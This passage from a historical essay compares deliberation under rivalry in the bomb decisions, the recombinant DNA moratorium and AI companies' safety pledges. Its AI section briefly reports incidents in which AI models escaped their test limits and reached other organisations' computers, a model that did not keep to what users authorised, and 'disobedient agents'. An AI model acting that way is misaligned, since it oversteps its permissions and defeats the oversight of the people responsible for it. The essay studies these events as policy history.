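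By then the Allies had also accepted the mass killing of civilians. In March 1945 a conventional air raid on Tokyo had killed about 100,000 people. A committee that asked only whether to burn another city would probably have said yes, however long it met. This supports the view that deliberation was futile more strongly than any detail of Japanese politics does, but it also implies that the moral failure happened earlier, when the Allies accepted such killing.

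Wellerstein's reading of Truman's diary gives some reason to think that more information would have mattered. On 25 July Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one", and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors rather than women and children. Most scholars don't take this at face value, but Wellerstein thinks Truman believed it. On 10 August, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been destroyed, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because he hated the thought of killing "all those kids". A third bomb would have been ready within about a week. If Wellerstein is right, Truman might at least have questioned the target if he had been told clearly in July who lived in Hiroshima.

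### International control

The effort to control the bomb after the war began with a serious cabinet discussion. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) record Stimson telling his colleagues that they had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, agreed, but Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, did not.

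In early 1946 a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, spent about two months on a plan for Acheson. Its members doubted that inspection alone would work. A country could legally run uranium mines and reactors for electricity and then divert material to bombs, and inspectors would have to prove what it intended. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed that an international authority own the mines and the dangerous plants. Any other such mine or plant would then be a violation in itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would still need about a year to make bombs, which would give the others time to respond.

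Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and working out the details of control later.

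Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have had the Americans destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some. Both sides could truthfully say that they wanted international control. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

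Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan, though the stated obstacles were the veto and the order of steps. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to accept foreign owners of Soviet mines. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude, in the summary quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that radical schemes of control can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also found that policy looked more like muddling through than grand strategy.

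In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, in order to bring them into a system of control. Ord thinks this would have risked little, since Soviet spies already had many of the secrets. He believes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt and that Churchill blocked the plan. However, that September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note that rejected the idea and called for an inquiry into Bohr's activities, so Roosevelt was either less persuaded than Bohr thought or easily talked out of it.

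### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Teller and others then called for an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei and has no obvious limit to its power.

The General Advisory Committee, the scientific advisers of the new Atomic Energy Commission, met from 28 to 30 October with Oppenheimer as chairman. The eight members present all opposed the hydrogen bomb programme. Six wrote that the bomb might become a weapon "of genocide" and that nobody should ever build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed first inviting other countries to promise not to develop it. They thought America's stock of atomic bombs was enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The committee also had technical doubts about the design and wanted more atomic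 weapons for the battlefield.

This was ethical deliberation in nearly the full sense, since it took place before anyone knew how to build the weapon and the advisers could advise the decision-makers directly. They also advised restraint despite strong rivalry. The commission voted three to two against the programme. Truman then asked Acheson, who had become secretary of state, Lilienthal, who now chaired the commission, and Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, for a recommendation. The three met as a group only twice before taking their recommendation to Truman on 31 January 1950, when Lilienthal explained his misgivings. According to Gordon Arneson, an aide to Acheson, the meeting with Truman lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

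The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later gave the best argument in Truman's favour. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness, and would have gone ahead anyway. Herbert York, a weapons scientist who worked on the American bomb, accepted that the Soviets might have continued. But he argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that waiting would have been safe, because the United States had enough atomic bombs to let the Soviets test first and then catch up. If York was right, Truman acted as though the United States had no lead when its lead was long enough for a pause.

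Oppenheimer's best-known remark about scientists and weapons comes from the hearing on his security clearance, on 13 April 1954. He was explaining why his opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He said that people argue about what to do with it only after it works, and that it had been the same with the atomic bomb. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a much better design. It resolved the committee's technical doubts but not its moral ones, since a bomb that worked could kill just as many people. By then the situation had also changed in other ways, because the Korean War had begun and Truman had already made his decision. Still, Oppenheimer did not mention the Russians in this explanation. In his account the appeal of a good solution was enough, which is closer to the efficiency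 explanation than to rivalry.

### Real and imagined rivals

The project started because the Allies feared a German bomb. That fear counts as rivalry, and it was reasonable given what the Allies knew, even though Germany had dropped out by 1942. Critics of the present AI race often cite the mistaken belief that Germany was still competing. But fear of Germany explains little about the summer of 1945. The Interim Committee believed that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in producing bombs, and the actual gap turned out to be four years. Two more months of discussion would not have given up that lead. The time pressure came from the war with Japan, in which every week of delay meant more deaths, and Japan had no bomb programme that worried the committee.

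The rivalry explanation fits the hydrogen bomb decision best. Rivalry led Truman to overrule an ethical argument that well-informed people had made in time. In 1945 the dissenters had hardly reached the president, largely because Groves controlled the mail and Bush banned talk about policy. Officials justified this secrecy as a way to keep the bomb from enemies, so it was partly a result of rivalry. But Soviet spies still passed on thousands of pages about the bomb during the war, and Szilard's petition never reached Truman.

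## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to move genes between species, and before anyone had been harmed, some of them asked whether this was safe. Unlike the scientists who petitioned Truman in 1945, the biologists controlled the work themselves.

### Cutting and joining DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that combines pieces from different organisms. Researchers could make it easily once they had an enzyme called EcoRI, which cuts DNA wherever a particular six-letter sequence occurs. The cut is staggered, so each end has the same short loose strand and any two ends will stick together. A second enzyme seals the join. A researcher can use EcoRI to cut out a frog gene and cut open a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA), mix them, and put the combined ring into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The bacterium copies the ring as it multiplies, and at one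 division every 20 minutes it becomes about a billion bacteria in ten hours.

People worried about the choice of bacterium because *E. coli* lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A strain carrying genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or genes from a tumour virus, might escape and keep multiplying.

### One laboratory stops first

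Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*. After she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her teacher there, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that by June 1972 Mertz had found a quick way to make the combined molecules. She sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria.

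Other people then did the experiment with safer genes. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the technique Mertz had published with a colleague. By March 1973 they had bacteria copying spliced plasmids. Later that year they worked with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, to copy a frog gene. Morrow had not told Berg about the work, and Berg was upset to lose credit for being first.

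Berg's case fits the claim that those who deliberate alone fall behind. The patents went to Cohen and Boyer and eventually earned their universities more than $200 million. But Berg's loss was limited, since he shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his work on recombinant DNA.

### The moratorium

Boyer described the plasmid experiment in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. Some of the younger scientists there were alarmed, and the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, asked the National Academy of Sciences in a letter to set up a panel on the dangers. The academy asked Berg to lead it.

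In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid. They advised care, but not a pause, for experiments with animal genes. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven who signed.

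Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the seven-month-old pause. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, now thought there was no danger. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Watson heckled the others for worrying about risks they could not even measure.

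The summary statement of the Asilomar Conference recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These precautions relied heavily on bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out some experiments, including any with DNA from the most dangerous microbes and any with cultures of more than ten litres that might make something harmful. They also wrote that many of the dangers might turn out to be smaller than they suspected.

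The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | A few more, such as not creating sprays |
| P3 | Lower air pressure in the whole laboratory, so that air leaks in and not out |
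| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |

They also set a level of biological containment. EK1 meant the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant an EK2 strain that had also passed feeding tests in animals. Even a weakened strain needed physical barriers, because ten litres of dense culture can hold 10 trillion bacteria, and about 100,000 of them would survive if all of it escaped.

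### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting about the building work in a local paper's classified advertisements. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who liked confronting Harvard, learned of the plan from a newspaper article in June. He asked whether recombinant DNA experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town.

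That summer the city council declared a three-month moratorium on the research and appointed a board of residents to study it. The members included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the board declined to discuss the philosophical questions that genetic engineering raised. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health checks for laboratory staff. The city enacted these recommendations and banned P4 work.

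The board noted in its report that its members had never worried about the universities losing grants or researchers. People outside the competition could consider the risks alone, while the scientists also had to consider who would win. Baltimore complained to his university that the city forbade work the NIH allowed: "We need to be cloning now." Some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

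### Why rivals kept the moratorium

Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974. Their leaders knew one another, and many of them got their EcoRI from Boyer. The NIH paid for most of the American research and could stop paying. Scientists had to publish to get credit for a discovery, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to announce it. There was no product to sell yet, and the delay lasted only months. The letter also left researchers free to splice frog and fruit-fly genes.

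The researchers also had reason to fear for themselves. Blood tests showed that everyone in Berg's laboratory had been exposed to SV40, though none had fallen ill. In the game with two developers, each does better to review its product if a disaster would do that developer enough harm, and here the first victims would probably have been the researchers and their technicians. The researchers also feared harsher rules from Washington, and Cobb thinks this is why most of them accepted reform.

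These conditions weaken the moratorium as evidence against the rivalry explanation. The scientists badly wanted to be first, but none of them fell behind the others by pausing, because the pause was short and everyone observed it.

### The race for insulin

In April 1976 Boyer and a young investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to make medicines using bacteria with spliced DNA. Its first big target was human insulin, since diabetics then depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. Genentech's main competitors were Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard. This was an even smaller group than the one that had kept the moratorium, and Boyer and Goodman had been close collaborators. Small numbers and friendship did so little to limit this competition that they can't have been the main reason for the earlier restraint.

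In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. According to Yi, he had misunderstood the rule. But after the team discovered the breach on 4 February, they kept working with the bacteria before eventually destroying them. Their published paper described using a different plasmid, which the NIH had certified only three weeks before they finished, and some suspected that they had not done the experiment as described. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

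UCSF depended on NIH money, but the threat of losing it was not enough to prevent a breach. A funder can punish only the breaches it hears about, and the need to publish is a poor safeguard if a paper can misdescribe the method.

Copying the human gene required a P4 laboratory, which Gilbert could not use in Cambridge. He took his experiments to Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in Britain. Genentech got around the problem more quickly by hiring two chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build the insulin gene from simple chemicals. The strictest rules applied to natural DNA from people and animals because it might carry a hidden virus, which an artificial gene could not.

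Genentech announced in September 1978 that its bacteria had made human insulin, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982. The firm had chosen the artificial gene largely to escape the regulations, but this also removed most of the danger the regulations were meant to prevent. Its approach was the safest of the three, and it succeeded first partly because the rules had slowed the other two.

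### Firms outside the rules

The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, and Congress never extended them to private companies. Stanford said it would require companies using its patent to follow the guidelines. But the manager who handled the patent admitted to the NIH that the main safeguard was the scientists' own restraint.

Some Californian firms avoided local rules through their choice of location. Genentech went to industrial South San Francisco, partly because its managers expected demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus, a firm in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

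Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found, wanted a laboratory close to Harvard and MIT, and in 1980 it chose Cambridge despite the city's strict rules. Those rules were in disarray because the city council had accidentally repealed them two years earlier. Biogen helped write the new ones, which passed in April 1981 and covered commercial production. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to let the city reconsider its permit every year. A plant with a 10 per cent chance of losing its permit each year would have only a 35 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years.

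A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to set up in Somerville and then Boston, neither of which had any rules. Somerville residents objected so strongly that the firm gave up its plans there, and Boston passed rules of its own after protests. The firm moved to Cambridge in 1982. Lenders later asked for proof that a company had gone through the city's approval process before financing a building. Scheffler argues from this history that firms came to prefer strict, settled rules to none.

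This is a kind of race to the top, though the firms wanted predictability more than safety. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president ended up taking samples from the sewers. The rules did no lasting damage to Cambridge, which is now at the centre of the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. But few cities without Harvard and MIT could have attracted those companies under such rules.

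### What Asilomar left out

At the opening session Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings from discussion. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but decided against it. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), said that the meeting had dealt with "the means, not the ends". The biologist Robert Sinsheimer had made much the same complaint in 1975, according to Inf'OGM (2025), another campaign site.

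The scientists' discussions only partly met the definition of ethical deliberation. They discussed how to use the technology and whether to attempt a few of the experiments at all, but they hardly discussed who should benefit.

Baltimore favoured a narrow agenda because he thought questions of ethics and politics would obscure the technical discussion. Berg later added that there had been too little time and that the applications were still too speculative. The narrow agenda probably helped a large meeting reach agreement within four days. The case for leaving out weapons looks weaker in hindsight. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that scientists thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled that problem. But the Soviet Union had already begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes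 that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

The meeting also did not discuss ownership. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium that both men had signed. Berg found out a few weeks before Asilomar and worried that publicity would disrupt the talks on safety. Most participants did not know about the application. Cohen maintained that the university had taken the initiative and that he would not profit personally. But Cobb thinks that if the application had become known, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

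### Judges in their own case

At an NIH hearing in 1976, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that the people drafting the guidelines might seem to have a conflict of interest, since they did the experiments being regulated. He wanted the NIH to consult non-scientists too. The usual defence of letting scientists write their own guidelines is that outsiders can't judge such technical work. *Pathogen Security* adds that guidelines are easier to update than laws as knowledge of the risks improves, and that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early.

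The Cambridge board is good evidence against the first part of that defence. Most of its members were not scientists, yet they studied the subject for months and reached a conclusion close to the NIH's. They also thought of precautions that the experts had left out.

### Were the dangers real?

By late 1978 the NIH was relaxing its guidelines. Biologists had discovered that genes from higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a gene that reached *E. coli* by accident was unlikely to work there. Over the next few years the NIH exempted some types of experiments from review and left more decisions to local committees. No engineered bacterium had caused an epidemic, and critics could fairly say that the moratorium had delayed useful research to prevent accidents that were never likely.

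Berg replied that the caution had helped the technology to succeed. The National Library of Medicine agrees that the pause slowed progress only briefly and did much to calm the public. It is hard to know how the public would have reacted without the pause. A better defence is that nobody knew in 1974 how small the danger was, and the scientists wrote a rule that they could relax as they learned more. In 1926 the committee on leaded petrol had also asked for continued research, but the government left that research to the industry.

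The danger was small, which limits what this case can teach. The evidence was soon reassuring, so none of these scientists ever had to decide whether to abandon a profitable technology for good.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from many fields returned to Asilomar to discuss biotechnology's future. Before they reached any conclusions, a coalition of civil-society groups published a statement saying that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves, as reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

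Participants at the meeting published 27 "entreaties", or earnest requests, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of attendees. They did not decide whether anyone should use the 1975 model again. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that in 1975 the scientists promised to limit their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules, whereas the entreaties mostly ask other people to act and so give a regulator no promise to enforce. But the entreaties represent more points of view than a single statement could, and they leave disagreements visible.

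One entreaty concerns AI systems that design biological molecules. It proposes several levels of access to data, modelled on the laboratory safety levels that came out of the 1975 Asilomar conference, along with screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It acknowledges that access levels alone would not be enough. Participants discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of many species. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month of its publication a user had added that data and released the altered model online.

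Cobb, who attended as both a historian and a participant, concluded that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality. He thinks that time has passed for AI, and that little regulation will be possible until the harm becomes overwhelming. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg had similarly advised publicly funded scientists to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. The Boston firms are a partial exception because they accepted strict rules after the money had arrived, although Cambridge already had a law in place by then.

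## AI companies and their promises of caution, 2018 to 2026

AI companies have promised caution while competing for customers, staff and investors, whereas the biologists who followed the 1974 moratorium did not yet have anything to sell. One can therefore compare what each company promised with what it did after a rival acted. The companies have a stake in how their conduct is judged, and outsiders can check few of their explanations for it.

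### OpenAI's offer to stop competing

OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory when it published its charter in April 2018. It feared that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to succeeding first. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

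OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise would do much to solve the coordination problem, because a leader is freer to slow down once its closest rival has joined it. But OpenAI alone would judge which projects shared its values and how close they were. In 2021 a group of its former researchers founded Anthropic, concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The two companies have competed closely since 2023, and OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. They came nearest to joining forces in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and approached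 Dario Amodei of Anthropic about replacing him and merging the companies. Amodei declined, and the board seems to have been looking for a chief executive rather than applying the charter.

The clause's terms were so loose that nobody at OpenAI had to weigh it and reject it because of a rival, and no published document shows anyone doing so.

### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had been working on a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, since at least 2021 but had kept it from the general public. That December, CNBC reported, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because a wrong answer would do more damage to Google's reputation.

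That caution did not last long. Google's managers declared a "code red", and in January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. A "green lane" would speed up reviews of whether the technology was fair and ethical. On 7 February, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

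The New York Times later quoted an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things they could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product of this kind tends to win in the long term. The presentation and the email are among the best evidence for the rivalry explanation in the AI industry, because both were written at the time, for colleagues rather than the public, and gave competition as the reason for changing how much care to take.

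Both companies kept some review. In March, Google opened its chatbot, Bard, only to adults on a waiting list in two countries. After long conversations with Bing produced threats and declarations of love, Microsoft acted within days to limit each conversation to five questions. Investors took about $100 billion off the value of Google's parent company after Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. These corrections fit Dafoe's point that competition preserves the kind of safety customers notice.

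### Ethics teams without a veto

Microsoft had an ethics and society team of about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 it moved most of them elsewhere, leaving about seven. It closed the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 redundancies. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting that October in which John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that he was under very high pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said that the pressures remained the same. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and said it had increased the number of people doing such work across the company.

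The recording was made a month before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's success cannot have caused the first cut. The best-known dispute at Google came even earlier, in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left after an argument over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. No rival was then selling a chatbot that threatened Google's business, but a manager who dislikes criticism of a product can silence the critic without pressure from a competitor.

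Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses these and other cases to describe how oversight loses its influence. By "ethics suppression" he means a situation in which a company has formal ethical oversight that makes little practical difference to its decisions, which is close to what crowding out means here. He distinguishes it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible. Under ethics suppression, the reviewers and the managers who appointed them may be quite sincere. Frimpong describes five mechanisms:

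1. Reviewers can advise but cannot stop or change a release.
2. Shorter development cycles leave time for the procedure but little for its substance.
3. Managers put speed and market position ahead of the reviewers' concerns.
4. Engineers, lawyers, policy staff and others each hold part of the responsibility, so nobody can settle a dispute.
5. The company publishes principles and reports, but their authors have little say in what it builds.

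Google's green lane is an example of shortened review, and Montgomery's answer shows a manager putting speed first. The list helps outsiders judge a company because it draws their attention to who can stop a release and how long they have to decide.

Frimpong's study provides weaker evidence that competition was the cause. He chose Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft partly because they faced strong competition and had had public disputes about ethics. Because he selected for both, the study can't show whether one produces the other, and he did not compare the four with a company that had no close rivals. He worked alone and used only public documents, so he could not observe private decisions. He acknowledges these limits and presents the study as a framework for others to test.

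### Jan Leike's resignation

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and gave its work to other groups. Fortune reported, citing former employees, that the team had never received the share of computing power it was promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

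Leike resigned in the same week that OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o. The launch came the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had compressed the model's safety tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch was stressful for the people involved.

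Leike named products, not rivals, as the cause, so the date alone is weak evidence that pressure from Google was responsible. A monopolist with impatient customers could also leave a safety team short of computing power. The case does show how a promise can fail without anyone withdrawing it, since OpenAI never announced a change to the 20 per cent pledge.

Few departing employees criticised the company as openly. That month, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, people who disparaged the company could lose their vested shares, and OpenAI then dropped the terms. The silence of staff who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

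### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one tester told the paper that some dangerous capabilities had been found only after two months. The paper's sources, most of them unnamed, attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automated tests had made it more efficient. That may be partly true, because a computer can repeat thousands of questions overnight, but automated tests don't replace a specialist who spends weeks trying to misuse a model.

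Four days later OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its most dangerous models need. Under a new clause, it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

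The clause shows that OpenAI expected rivals' conduct to affect its own and wrote a procedure for partly lowering its safeguards in response, though it does not prove that the company has lowered any. Anthropic had included a similar provision in a footnote to its policy in October 2024. A reasonable argument for such clauses is that once one company has released a dangerous capability, a second adds less danger by doing the same. But if several companies reserve the right to follow, one careless release can lead them to keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another.

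### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. This was the industry's clearest promise of restraint because it applied regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and would instead publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone if competitors were advancing rapidly. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

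This is the best-documented broken promise of the series because Anthropic itself gave rivalry as the reason. Anthropic may also be right that a company that stops alone loses its influence over the others, and that the world then gets the same technology from someone else. But every competitor can make this argument, including the least careful one, which will also think itself best placed to win. When the Staffordshire potters made the same argument in 1863, they at least petitioned for a law as well.

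In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. In *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Tech Trenches, a blog by a software engineer, argues that responsibility had always been a market position for the company and could not survive its growth. The engineer points out that Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public and then warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to build. Anthropic (2026) did announce on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the regulator. However, the order of events does not reveal the company's motive, and the timing of the warning does not affect whether it is true.

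### The slowdown of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for more coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its staff had signed (Fortune, 2026). The letter shows that people inside the companies were still concerned, but it also supports the rivalry explanation because the signatories were asking for a common rule.

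The pauses began soon afterwards, following incidents in which AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic got past the limits of their tests and reached other organisations' computers. In August Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

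OpenAI paused again in September, this time suspending the training of its most capable models and their use with outside tools. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. Giving up a finished product that it could have sold is more costly for a company than postponing an experiment, but OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a strong new model on the market.

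In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing frontier AI development. He said he had been convinced by AI systems' growing role in building their successors and by an incident at OpenAI that showed what a large group of disobedient agents might do if they were more capable. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

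Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Amodei asked for government help with the second step because some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult. He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

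### The second essay

Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company delayed the start of one training run and continued with smaller research projects, though several headlines called this a pause. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are still not good enough in January.

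In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the pause's main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

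Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

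A fixed wait slows AI development proportionally more when development is fast. Suppose a company produces a better model every 90 days and uses each one to help build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 16 per cent, and a 75-day wait by at most 83 per cent. If AI had already cut the cycle to 30 days, the same waits could lengthen it by up to 47 and 250 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

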